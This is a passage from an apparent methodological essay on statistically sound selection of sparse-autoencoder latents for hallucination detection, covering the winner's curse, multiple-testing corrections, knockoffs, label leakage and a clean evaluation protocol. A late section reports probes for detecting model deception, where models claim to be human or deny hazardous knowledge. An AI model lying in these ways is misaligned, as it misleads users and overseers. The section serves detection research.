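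The smaller class limits how much extra data can help. With 100 false spans, 900 true ones and no ties, the expected best score falls from 0.66 to 0.62. Adding more true spans barely lowers it further, because the 100 false spans remain a small sample. This matters for hallucination data when errors are much rarer than correct details.

Every additional choice in the search adds candidates. Also accepting latents that are more active on true spans doubles the number of candidates and raises the expected maximum from 3.99 to 4.15. Searching an SAE of the same size at each of 26 layers gives 425,984 candidates and an expected best score of 0.69 with 100 spans per class. Trying three pooling rules and both signs at every layer gives about 2.6 million candidates and an expected best score of 0.71. Trying SAEs of several widths adds more. These expected values are upper limits because many candidates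 are closely related, such as the maximum and mean of one latent's activations, or similar latents in neighbouring layers. If a researcher reports only the winning layer and pooling rule, readers can't judge how wide the search was.

### Why real effects look too large as well

Most searches probably include some latents that are related to the label. Even then, the top-ranked latent's score is too high on average, because among latents with equally strong real effects, the one whose score was raised most by chance ranks highest. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

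Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for its size. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the candidates' true scores and $e$ the standard deviation of the measurement noise. The reliability $R$ is the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from real differences. If both distributions are normal, the best of $M$ candidates overstates its true score by an average of

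$$(1-R)\,\sqrt{s^2+e^2}\;E_M, \qquad R=\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}$$

Suppose the true AUROCs of 16,384 latents have a standard deviation of 0.03 around 0.5. With 100 spans per class, the sampling noise has a standard deviation of 0.041, so the reliability is 0.35. The top-ranked latent will score about 0.70 on average, but its true AUROC will be only about 0.57. With 1,000 spans per class, the reliability rises to 0.84, and the top-ranked latent will score about 0.63 with a true AUROC of 0.61. Noise in the smaller sample therefore makes the researcher choose a worse latent as well as overestimate it.

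Hu and Tang tested the formula on language models that rewrite their own instructions. The models produced four rewrites at a time, and Hu and Tang scored each one on a small set of questions and on a larger held-out set. With 16 questions in the small set, the top-scoring rewrite's lead over the average rewrite shrank on the held-out questions to between 1 and 51% of its original size, depending on the setting. The formula predicted this percentage to within about 6 points on average. The test involved only four candidates at a time, far fewer than a search over latents does.

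A researcher can also use the formula to correct the winner's lead. This involves estimating the reliability from the scores, by subtracting the known noise variance from the observed variance across candidates, and then shrinking the lead accordingly. In one of Hu and Tang's tests with 16 questions, this correction reduced the average error in the winners' leads from 5.0 percentage points to 0.6, although estimates from single runs were imprecise.

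The correction is harder for latents because a frequent latent has a noisier AUROC than a rare one. A few latents may also have far larger effects than the rest, and applying the same reliability to every latent would then shrink the best ones too much. In simulations, *Valuing Winners* (2026) found that the winner's curse is largest when samples are small and candidates are nearly tied, and small when one candidate is clearly best. A latent that leads the ranking by 0.15 therefore needs less correction than one that leads by 0.002. Some corrections in the simulations made the winner look worse than it was.

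### The cost measured on 2,047 datasets

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measured the effect of choosing a classifier by its test score. The study used 2,047 two-class tabular datasets and a pool of 19 configurations of random forests, logistic regressions and decision trees. One procedure took the configuration with the best test score out of $k$ random ones, and the clean procedure took a configuration at random. With $k = 10$, the first procedure's reported AUROC was 0.040 higher on average, and it was higher in 92% of the datasets.

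With one configuration there is nothing to choose from, so the difference should be about zero. Instead it averaged −0.021 and was positive in only 20% of the datasets. Roth attributes this to the noise in a single test score, but such noise should nearly cancel over 2,047 datasets, and from Roth's figures the average is about 25 standard errors below zero. Something in the comparison probably favours the clean procedure. Roth notes elsewhere that a clean baseline can benefit from choosing among models on validation data, which would make the difference more negative. If the same offset of about 0.02 applies at every $k$, the true inflation from choosing among ten configurations is about 0.06.

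Part of the increase is real, because some configurations are better than others. To separate this part from luck, Roth compared the total increase with the gain from choosing the best of ten random seeds for the same algorithm, assuming that seeds do not differ in true quality. On datasets near the median size of 1,900 rows, the two gains were similar, which suggests that about 90% of the gain from choosing configurations was luck. With 10,000 rows, choosing seeds gained only 0.005, while choosing configurations gained 0.039.

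The 90% figure is uncertain. In one of Roth's experiments the best of ten seeds gained 0.045, but in another it gained only 0.016 for random forests and nothing for logistic regression. A smaller gain from seeds would mean that less of the gain from configurations was due to luck. The size of the effect may also differ for latents, because there are far more than ten of them and they aren't trained to predict the label.

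### Shuffled labels and stricter thresholds

The most direct remedy is to score the chosen latent on an evaluation split that wasn't used to choose it. This removes the inflation on average but leaves ordinary sampling noise. Hu and Tang found that 64 fresh questions were enough to remove the average bias from a reported gain, though single estimates were still off by about 6 percentage points. When labels are too scarce for a separate split, a researcher can instead calculate how well the top-ranked latent would have scored by chance.

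A permutation test does this by shuffling the labels among the spans, which breaks any link between latents and labels but keeps the activations as they are. The researcher reruns the whole search on the shuffled labels, records the winner's score, and repeats this many times. If $b$ of $B$ shuffled searches produce a winner at least as good as the real one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+B}$$

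If the highest correlation in 20 of 999 shuffles is at least as high as the highest correlation with the real labels, $p$ is 0.021. The test doesn't require a normal approximation, and it handles ties and correlations between latents correctly because shuffling the labels leaves both unchanged.

The rerun must repeat every step that used the labels. If the researcher tried 26 layers and three pooling rules, each shuffled search must try them all. Shuffling the labels only for the winning latent would compare the best of thousands with a typical useless latent. With 100 spans per class and no ties, 95% of useless latents score below 0.57, while the best of 16,384 useless latents exceeds 0.68 in about 5% of searches. A winner at 0.64 would therefore look highly significant next to a typical useless latent, but unremarkable next to the best of 16,384. Shuffling also needs care when several spans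 come from the same answer, because their labels may not be interchangeable with those of other spans.

Nikolopoulos similarly argues for running a complete trading workflow on simulated markets that contain no signal. Established corrections in finance, such as White's Reality Check, adjust the significance of the best strategy for the number of strategies tried. Nikolopoulos objects that researchers often don't know this number, because they choose what to try next based on earlier results. The same problem arises when someone browses latents informally before choosing a ranking rule.

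Another approach is to compute a p-value for each latent and set a stricter threshold. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about 819 of 16,384 useless latents would pass. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.000003 here and keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%. With 100 spans per class, a latent then needs an AUROC of about 0.68 to pass, the same cut-off that the permutation test gives for independent latents. When latents are correlated, Bonferroni is stricter than it needs to be.

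The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure allows some false positives in exchange for finding more latents. It controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of useless latents among those selected. The researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

and keeps the first $k$ latents. If $q$ is 10% and 200 of 16,384 latents pass, the last of them needs a p-value of at most 0.0012, or an AUROC of about 0.62. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, point out that the procedure needs valid p-values and that its guarantee holds only when they are independent or depend on each other in certain ways.

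Neither correction changes the top-ranked latent's AUROC, so a latent can pass the Bonferroni threshold and still have an inflated score. A latent can also pass when its effect is small. With 100,000 spans per class, an AUROC of 0.506 would be enough. The surname latent from the earlier example would pass easily, because rare surnames really are more common among the invented spans and the corrections account only for chance, not for confounds.

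### Knockoffs

The tests so far consider each latent's association with the label on its own. If one latent tracks something related to the label and another tends to fire on the same spans, both will pass, although the second adds no information. Candès and colleagues developed a method called Model-X knockoffs to answer a narrower question, which is whether a latent helps to predict the label once all the other latents are known. A latent is null in this sense if

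$$a_j \perp y \mid a_{-j}$$

that is, if its activation $a_j$ is independent of the label $y$ given the activations $a_{-j}$ of the other latents.

The method starts by generating a fake copy of each latent, called a knockoff, without using the labels. Swapping any latent with its knockoff must leave the joint distribution of all latents and knockoffs unchanged. Shuffling a latent's activations would not work, because it would destroy the latent's correlation with the other latents. A null latent that fires alongside an informative one would then look better than its shuffled copy.

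The researcher next fits one classifier to the real latents and the knockoffs together. With an L1-penalised logistic regression, each latent's knockoff statistic is the difference between the sizes of two coefficients:

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the latent's coefficient and $\tilde\beta_j$ is its knockoff's. An informative latent should have a clearly positive $W_j$. For a null latent, the original is no more useful to the classifier than the knockoff, so $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative.

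This symmetry makes it possible to estimate the number of false discoveries. If four latents have a $W$ of −0.2 or lower, then about four null latents probably have a $W$ of 0.2 or higher. The threshold $\tau$ is the smallest $t$, among the observed sizes of $W$, for which the estimated share of false discoveries is at most $q$:

$$\frac{1+\#\{j: W_j \le -t\}}{\max\big(1,\;\#\{j: W_j \ge t\}\big)} \le q$$

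If 60 latents have a $W$ of at least 0.2, the ratio is 5/60, or 0.083, so a researcher who sets $q$ at 10% can keep all 60. Because of the added 1 in the numerator, the researcher must keep at least ten latents or none at that $q$, so this version of the method cannot pick out just one hallucination latent.

The guarantee depends on knowing the joint distribution of the latents. A researcher can estimate this distribution without labels by running the model on as much text as needed. Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018) show in *Robust inference with knockoffs* that the false discovery rate can rise in proportion to the errors in estimating how each variable depends on the others. They also point to cases in which knockoffs that matched only the means and covariances failed to control the rate because the real variables had heavy tails. SAE latents pose the same difficulty because most of them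 are zero on most text and occasionally very large.

### Enkhbayar's 129 "real" features

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied knockoffs to an SAE with 32,768 latents, trained on layer 3 of the language model Pythia-70M. The labels marked 4,096 movie-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative. Estimating the covariances of all the latents would have required far more sentences, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 latents with the highest average activation. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, the method selected 129 of them, with a threshold of 0.158 on $W$.

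Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 latents encode information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The claim about the 75% doesn't follow, because a latent can be related to sentiment and still not be selected. If two latents carry the same information about sentiment, neither adds anything once the other is known, so both are null however well they predict the label. A latent with a weak effect may also fail to reach the threshold.

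Passing the test is also weaker evidence than the word "real" suggests. The test accounts only for the other 511 latents in the reduced set, so a latent may pass because it correlates with one of the 32,256 that Enkhbayar left out. Choosing latents by activity doesn't use the labels, so it doesn't favour latents that match them by chance. But Enkhbayar acknowledges that it could miss rare but important latents, and these may include some that respond to strongly emotional words.

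The 10% false discovery rate is itself in doubt. Enkhbayar writes in the list of contributions that the approach assumes nothing about normality, but describes a Gaussian surrogate for the distribution of the latents in the abstract and draws the knockoffs from a normal distribution with matching means and covariances. One of the highest-ranked latents fires on only 5.2% of the sentences. A normally distributed copy of it would almost never be exactly zero and would often be negative, so swapping the two would visibly change the data. Barber and colleagues' results imply that the false discovery rate could then exceed 10%, but Enkhbayar didn't measure by how much. One could test this by generating artificial labels from a few known latents and counting how many others the method selects.

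Even with perfect knockoffs, the guarantee limits only the average share of false discoveries over repeated experiments. Enkhbayar writes that researchers could report that at most 10% of the 129 discoveries are false, but the share in any one experiment can be higher. The knockoffs are also random, so a different draw could change which latents are selected, and Enkhbayar used a single random seed.

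The supporting figures add little. The selected latents have much higher values of $W$ than the rejected ones (Cohen's $d$ of 1.79), but Enkhbayar selected them for their high $W$. Splitting normally distributed noise into its top quarter and the rest gives a $d$ of about 2.5. The paper also reports a classifier with an accuracy of 77.4%, measured on the sentences used to train it. It describes this classifier in one place as using only the selected latents and in another as using all 512 latents and their knockoffs. Either way, the accuracy doesn't measure how well the 129 latents would predict the sentiment of new reviews.

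Enkhbayar also interprets the latents with the most negative $W$ as misleading ones that a simple correlation ranking would select, but doesn't report how they would have ranked by correlation. A negative $W$ shows only that the classifier gave more weight to the copy than to the latent itself in that fit. Null latents should have negative values about half the time, and the method relies on this to estimate its errors.

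The result suggests only that 129 of the 512 most active latents carry information about these sentiment labels that the other active latents do not. It doesn't establish that the model uses this information. Enkhbayar ablated none of the latents and accepts that a statistical association need not be causal. Guo and colleagues note that controlling selection errors does not test the effect of an intervention.

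## How labels leak into a held-out test

Scoring a chosen latent on fresh spans gives a fair estimate only if the labels of those spans did not influence the detector. They can influence it if a researcher ranks the latents before splitting the data, puts related spans on both sides of the split, adjusts the detector on the test spans, or reuses the test spans too often. The reported score then looks held out, but it can still be inflated by some of the luck that put the latent at the top of the ranking.

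### Ranking the latents before splitting the data

The easiest mistake is to rank the latents on all the spans, keep the best 50, and then cross-validate a classifier that uses them. Cross-validation divides the spans into folds, fits the classifier on all but one, scores it on the one left out, and repeats this until each fold has been left out once. The test fold's labels were already used to choose the 50 latents, even though they aren't used to fit the classifier.

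Ranking latents on the full dataset before cross-validating can greatly inflate the AUROC. Suppose there are 16,384 independent latents, none of them related to the label, and 100 spans per class. The best 50 will have AUROCs of about 0.62 by chance. These small chance differences add up, so summing the 50 standardised activations gives an AUROC of about 0.98, although the true value is 0.5. Cross-validating after the ranking leaves this figure unchanged because the sum has no weights to fit, and the same is true of the inflated score of a single latent.

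Researchers who classified tumours by gene activity faced this problem long before SAEs existed. They measured thousands of genes in few tissue samples, and some reported rules that used only a few genes and seemed to make almost no errors. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, found that these rules had been tested on the same samples used to choose the genes, or cross-validated only after the genes were chosen. When they repeated the gene selection in every round of cross-validation on two published datasets, the error was no longer zero.

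A similar dispute arose in brain imaging. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) argued in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* that many reported correlations between brain activity and personality, often above 0.8, were higher than the reliability of the measurements should allow. A researcher can get such figures by searching a scan for the locations that correlate best with a personality score and then reporting the correlation at those locations. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, called using the same data for selection and analysis "double dipping". Critics accepted that this creates a bias but disputed its size, which they estimated at about 0.12 from Vul and colleagues' own figures.

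Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, measured the effect of this leak on blood samples from 40 people with Parkinson's disease and 19 without. They ranked 22,277 probes, which measure gene activity, by how strongly their readings differed between patients and controls, and gave the top 50 to a penalised linear classifier. The cross-validated AUROC was 0.998 when they ranked the probes using everyone's labels, and 0.711 when they repeated the ranking inside each training fold, with the same folds and the same kind of classifier. With only 59 people, the 95% interval for the difference is wide, from 0.10 to 0.48.

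Datta and Miranda Soberanis also ranked the probes by variance, which uses no labels, and found no inflation. The AUROC was 0.502 when they ranked the probes on everyone and 0.518 when they ranked them inside the folds. This comparison is limited because the classifier found little signal in the high-variance probes. In a fit with 1,000 of them, the penalty set every coefficient to zero, so that fit could not have shown a leak.

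*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) provides better evidence that label-free steps do little harm. It reports 600 paired comparisons on eight tabular datasets, most of which the classifiers could predict well. Scaling the features or filling in missing values before the split changed the AUROC by about 0.001 or less on average. Roth found equally small effects from scaling and binning in the much larger collection of datasets. Sharma warns that other label-free steps can still bias a test in either direction. A filter that removes latents by their firing rate on general text is therefore probably safe, but computing the rates without the evaluation spans has no downside.

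Selecting features by label before the split inflated scores by only 0.019 on average in Sharma's benchmark, far less than in the Parkinson's data. The largest inflation in any of the benchmark's datasets was 0.051. The number of candidate features per example probably explains much of the gap. Sharma added 150 to 300 columns of noise to each dataset, so even the smallest dataset had about one feature per row, while the Parkinson's data has 378 probes per person. Ranking 16,384 latents on 200 spans gives 82 candidates per span, which is closer to the Parkinson's data than to a typical tabular dataset. With 10,000 spans, there would be fewer than two candidates per span.

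The researcher can prevent this leak by ranking the latents on the selection split alone, or by repeating the ranking within each training fold. A strong latent can still score as well on held-out data. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, one latent had an AUROC of 0.832 on the data used to find it and 0.840 on held-out data.

### Separating spans that belong together

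Spans from the same answer share a subject, a style and often a label, since a model that invents one detail about an obscure person is likely to invent others. Suppose an answer about an obscure botanist contains 18 invented details and two true ones, and its spans are divided evenly between the selection and evaluation splits. A latent that fires on botany will look like a hallucination latent in both splits.

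A random split separates nearly every answer in this way. If 50 answers have 20 spans each and the researcher puts a random 20% of the spans in the evaluation split, about 49 of the answers will have spans on both sides. In *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026) had models answer each question ten times and found that a random 75/25 split of the answers put about 94% of questions on both sides. They then trained the same detectors with all the answers to a question kept on the same side. The random split had raised the AUROC by less than one point to 13 points (on a scale of 100), depending on the detector and dataset. The largest difference was for an existing detector, which scored 81.0 with the random split and 67.7 with questions kept together. The two ways of splitting give training and test sets of almost the same size,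 so readers cannot tell from the reported totals which one a researcher used.

Labels can leak even when each question is kept on one side of the split, if other questions about the same person fall on the other side. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on questions that ask a model to identify a scientist from clues, with several questions per scientist. A probe on Llama's hidden states scored 0.904 when they split the questions at random. When they kept each person's questions together, it scored 0.765 according to their table but 0.730 according to their text. Their own detector, which measures how the model's answer changes when they remove a keyword, lost only about 0.01. The hidden-state probe may have learned to recognise particular people, although the two tests also averaged results differently.

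Datta and Miranda Soberanis found the same effect in voice recordings from 32 people, with six or seven recordings each. Their classifier for Parkinson's disease had an AUROC of 0.892 when they split the recordings at random and 0.693 when they kept each person's recordings on the same side of the split.

Grouping does not always lower the score. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes probes that detect corrupted reasoning, tested on many variants of the same base problems. Grouping the variants by base problem changed the AUROC by at most 0.003 in five models. One of these probes scored 0.996 on unfamiliar problems, so testing it on familiar ones could hardly have raised its score.

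Related spans also make a dataset smaller than it looks. If any two spans from the same answer have correlation $\rho$, the variance of an average over answers with $m$ spans each is $1+(m-1)\rho$ times what it would be for independent spans. Dividing the number of spans $n$ by this factor gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho} = \frac{1000}{1+19\times 0.2} = \frac{1000}{4.8} \approx 208$$

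If spans in the same answer have a correlation of 0.2, 1,000 spans from 50 answers give about as much information as 208 independent spans. Labelling more spans in those 50 answers barely helps, since the effective sample size can never exceed 50/0.2, or 250. Spreading the 1,000 spans over 200 answers raises the effective sample size to 556. In *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, Lazic (2010) found that 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* had treated dependent observations as independent, and suspected another 36% of doing so.

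The relevant correlation is between the spans' contributions to the score. For a latent unrelated to the label, it is roughly the within-answer correlation of the activations times that of the labels. Activations that correlate at 0.5 and labels that correlate at 0.4 give the 0.2 in the example. If labels within an answer are no more alike than labels from different answers, the product is zero and nothing is lost.

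The same arithmetic shows how much luck survives a random split. Divide the 1,000 spans at random into halves, so that each half has about $k=10$ spans from every answer. A useless latent's scores on the two halves then have a correlation of

$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho} = \frac{2}{2.8} \approx 0.71$$

With 16,384 independent useless latents of this kind and balanced classes, the selected latent would have an AUROC of about 0.67 on the selection half and about 0.62 on the evaluation half. If the researcher kept each answer entirely within one half, the selected latent would average 0.5 on the evaluation half. Latents that fire on scattered single words have a lower within-answer correlation, so they would keep less of their chance advantage on the evaluation half.

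### Adjusting the detector on the test spans

A researcher may rank the latents without the evaluation labels but still use those labels to choose the layer, the threshold or the sign (whether high activation counts as true or false). With 100 evaluation spans per class, choosing the threshold that works best on those spans raises a useless latent's average accuracy from 50% to about 54%, and choosing the sign as well raises it to about 56%. If the researcher tests one useless latent from each of 26 layers and reports the best layer, the reported AUROC will average about 0.58, or less if the layers' errors are correlated.

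These effects are smaller than those of ranking thousands of latents on the test data. *Very Important Pool (VIP) genes* similarly describes the bias in gene selection as most severe when researchers choose genes using the whole dataset, and less severe when they use the validation samples only to pick among gene subsets built from the training samples.

Papers on hallucination commonly report results at the best layer. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) gives each probe's AUROC at the layer with the highest average over three random seeds. Averaging over seeds evens out the randomness of training, but if the same test questions are used to choose the layer and compute the score, the score still depends partly on luck in which questions were in the test set. The best probes beat the best methods based on repeated sampling by at least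 0.367 in every comparison. Choosing among a few dozen layers could hardly produce a gap that large, but it could easily change which of two similar layers looks better.

The remedy sometimes requires more data than the researcher has set aside. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes a hallucination detector that blends two scores, using a weight chosen from 21 values on the evaluation data. Its authors acknowledge this and explain that choosing the weight on the training data would not fix the problem. They had fitted both components on that data, and a component that has memorised its training examples looks more reliable there than it is, so it would receive too much weight. They conclude that choosing the weight fairly requires a third split. The inflation is probably small because they chose only one weight and had 2,700 test responses.

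### Going back to the same test spans

The evaluation labels can also leak through the researcher. Someone tests a latent, finds the score disappointing, changes the pooling rule and tests again on the same spans. No program fits to the evaluation labels, but each score gives the researcher some information about them. If 20 versions all have a true AUROC of 0.70 and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best measured score with 100 spans per class will average about 0.75. Reporting only the last version doesn't avoid this bias if the researcher stopped because the score was good. Reading the misclassified evaluation spans and adding a filter for them is worse, because the spans reveal much more about the labels than a single score does.

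Researchers can prevent this leak by exploring only on the selection split and using the evaluation split once. If they have already used the evaluation split several times, they need new labelled groups of spans. Dwork and colleagues proposed a compromise in 2015, the reusable holdout, which adds controlled noise to the test results so that researchers can reuse the test data with a known limit on the error. Roth prefers a stricter rule that allows one assessment per session, because software can enforce it. Neither approach helps if researchers browsed the latents on the full dataset before deciding what to test.

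### A protocol for a clean test

The following procedure closes all of these leaks:

1. Put spans in the same group if they share an answer, an entity, a source document or a prompt template. Merge any groups that overlap.
2. Assign whole groups at random to a selection split and an evaluation split, and set the evaluation split aside.
3. Inside the selection split, run cross-validation with whole groups in each fold. Repeat the ranking and every other step that uses labels within each training fold. Use the results to choose the layer, pooling rule, separation score and number of latents.
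4. Run the chosen procedure once on the whole selection split. Write down the resulting latents with their signs and threshold, and freeze them.
5. Score the frozen detector once on the evaluation split.
6. Draw whole groups from the evaluation split with replacement until there are as many as in the original, and recompute the score. Do this about 2,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.
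7. Run the frozen detector on text from a new source, labelled by new annotators.

Merging in the first step puts all the spans in a single group if every prompt uses the same template or one famous person appears in most of the answers. The researcher then has to drop one of the links and test it in the last step instead, for example by collecting answers to a different template.

The cross-validation in step 3 tests a procedure for choosing latents, and that procedure may choose different ones in each fold. In the Parkinson's data, a later analysis selected 50 probes in each of 15 training folds, but only five probes were selected in at least 80% of the folds. A good cross-validated score would therefore be weak evidence that a particular latent is "the hallucination latent" if the procedure chose a different one in most folds. Datta and Miranda Soberanis found that scikit-learn's GroupKFold,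 a standard tool for grouped folds, produced the same partition every time they shuffled the rows, so ten "repeats" all used the same split.

The bootstrap in step 6 draws whole groups because drawing single spans would treat the example's 1,000 spans as independent and make the interval less than half as wide as it should be. The interval is still rough when the evaluation split has only a dozen or so groups. Intervals based on the spread between cross-validation folds are a poor substitute because the folds share most of their training data. Roth found that the usual nominal 95% intervals contained the AUROC from a large held-out set only 55% of the time.

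### What a clean split cannot repair

A split protects against chance correlations and against recognising familiar items, but not against a confound present in both halves. The rare-surname latent from the earlier example would pass the first six steps and keep its AUROC of 0.85, even if no surname appeared in both halves.

The Parkinson's data contains a confound of this sort. Datta and Miranda Soberanis inferred from codes in the file names that participants came from two recruitment groups, one with 18 patients and 18 controls and the other with 22 patients and one control. A detector that recognised only the second group would flag 55% of patients and 5% of controls, for an AUROC of 0.75. A random split would reproduce that figure because both groups would be in both halves. Gene activity did differ between the groups, and a classifier could use it to tell them apart among patients alone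 with an AUROC of 0.906. Within the balanced group of 36, the AUROC for diagnosis was still 0.838, so recruitment is probably not the whole explanation, but the 95% interval is wide, from 0.63 to 1.00.

Shuffling the test labels doesn't expose a confound. *PARALLAX* (2026), which looks for flaws in hallucination benchmarks, scores a fitted probe against shuffled test labels and treats an AUROC near 0.5 as a pass. But any fixed set of scores has an average AUROC of 0.5 against shuffled labels, so a probe that relies on a leak or a confound passes as easily as a sound one. *PARALLAX* also compares each probe with a baseline that uses only the text, which is more informative.

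Differences in difficulty between questions can also raise a clean score. A latent that is active throughout every answer about an obscure subject will separate many false spans from true ones, but it cannot show which detail in a given answer is wrong. Sharma and colleagues therefore also report an AUROC that compares only responses to the same question. A detector that gives all responses to a question the same score gets exactly 50% on this measure, even if its overall AUROC is high. The equivalent for spans is to compare true spans only with false spans from the same answer.

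The last step of the protocol, testing on new text with new annotators, can expose a confound if the confound is weaker in the new text or if the annotators judge by different rules. For example, Obeso and colleagues count "insufficient information" verdicts as hallucinated. A latent that responds to obscure subjects would predict those verdicts in both halves of any split, even for details that are true. The latent's score would fall if new annotators confirmed some of those details in printed archives, but it would stay the same if they applied the same rule with the same search engine.

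## How selected latents compare with simple classifiers

A latent can predict the label well on a clean held-out test even if the SAE hasn't isolated the concept, because the model's activations may hold so much information about the label that almost any way of reading them would do well. Interpreting the latent's score therefore requires comparing it with the scores of simpler methods that read the same activations.

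Even random directions can predict a label. Suppose a linear probe reaches an AUROC of 0.87, as Obeso and colleagues' did, and the two classes differ by a shift along the probe's direction, with equal and normally distributed variation in every direction. A direction whose cosine similarity to the probe's is $c$ then has an AUROC of

$$\Phi(1.126\,c)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\Phi(1.126)$ is 0.87. If the activations vary over only 50 dimensions, the best of 16,384 random directions will have a $c$ of about 0.53 and a true AUROC of about 0.72. If they vary equally over 3,500 dimensions, the best will reach only 0.53. Real activations vary far more along some directions than others, so the figure for a real model probably lies somewhere between. Unlike the lucky scores of useless latents, it would hold up on any number of new spans.

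### Adding latents to a set of ordinary classifiers

The broadest comparison so far is *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., ICML 2025). Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 two-class datasets, with tasks such as predicting whether a headline ran on a front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They ran Gemma-2-9B on each text and recorded the layer-20 activation at the last token. To build an SAE probe, they ranked latents by the absolute difference in mean activation between the classes, using only the training data, and fitted an L1-penalised logistic regression to the top 16 or 128.

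The baselines were five kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. For each dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method that did best on validation data, so that test labels didn't influence the choice, and measured how adding SAE probes to the options changed the test score. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes lowered the average test score slightly.

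Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions. If a few latents already match the concept, a classifier should need less data to find them and should be harder to mislead with wrong labels. They tested four such conditions:

| Condition | What changed | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples in one class | No average gain |
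| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average gain |
| Covariate shift | Test texts translated or altered, in eight datasets | Often worse than logistic regression |

In the last two conditions, the validation data no longer resembles the test data, so the study compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression. In the other conditions, the practitioner chose SAE probes for as many as 40 datasets at some settings but gained nothing on average.

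Kantamneni and Engels had earlier reached a more favourable conclusion in a blog post originally titled "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!" After a two-week project on just over 60 datasets, they reported that SAE probes beat the best baseline in 27% of combinations of dataset and training size, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 training examples. With heavy label noise, SAE probes beat logistic regression on more than 60% of the datasets. When they expanded the work into the paper, they added a note to the post in which they called the new results "substantially more negative" and withdrew the claim that SAE probes are a useful addition to a practitioner's tools.

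Part of the change comes from asking a stricter question, because winning on 35% of datasets doesn't help someone who can't tell in advance which datasets those are. The reversal on label noise is harder to explain, since the post and the paper both used logistic regression as the baseline. The post's SAE had a million latents and the paper's had 16,000, so the choice of SAE may explain some of the difference.

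### When the test text changes

A latent that had isolated a concept should keep working when the wording changes. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets, the task is to detect whether a text contains the phrase "living room". The best latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English test texts but 0.64 on French translations, and it didn't fire on the French phrase. For two tasks with poor transfer, removing latents whose descriptions seemed irrelevant raised the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the distribution shift had lowered it. They concluded that the relevant latents themselves generalised badly. In the earlier post, Subhash and Josh attributed the failures across languages to the Gemma SAEs' mostly English training data.

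Deception is a harder test, because a model can lie in many ways. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained several kinds of probe on 1,000 examples from a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and tested them on four other kinds of lie. For Gemma-2-27B, they compared probes on the layer-31 activations with probes on all 131,072 latents of a Gemma Scope SAE at the same layer. They also estimated a ceiling by asking the model whether its last response was deceptive, and training a probe on half of each test set to read the activations at the end of that question. The AUROCs were:

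| Kind of lie | Logistic probe, activations | Logistic probe, SAE | Ceiling, activations | Ceiling, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about itself, such as claiming to be human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answers in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

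The ceilings show that both representations contain information about most of these lies. The probes trained on other lies mostly failed to detect it, and using the SAE didn't help. On denials of hazardous knowledge, these probes tended to score honest responses as more deceptive than lies.

Moustafa and colleagues say that SAE features improve some probes on the two harm-related sets, unlike on the others. The AUROCs barely support this. For wrong answers in a harmful context, two kinds of probe gained 0.01 with SAE features, and the average stayed at 0.51. For denials of hazardous knowledge, all seven kinds did worse. One probe's recall on these denials rose from 0.20 to 0.36, but recall at a fixed threshold can rise just because a probe flags more responses. They tested only one SAE layer and did no significance tests, so small differences in either direction mean little. They also gave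 the probes every latent, so their results concern the SAE as a representation rather than any selected latent.

### Reading the whole answer

Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token in their main experiments, whereas hallucination researchers often pool latents over a span or an answer. In a further test, Kantamneni's team took each latent's maximum over all tokens and again kept 128 latents. SAE probes then beat the baselines, which still used only the last token, on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%.

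They then gave the baseline a way to read every token. Their attention-pooled probe computes

$$\sum_t w_t\,(\mathbf{x}_t\cdot\mathbf{v}), \qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\mathbf{x}_t\cdot\mathbf{q}}}{\sum_s e^{\mathbf{x}_s\cdot\mathbf{q}}}$$

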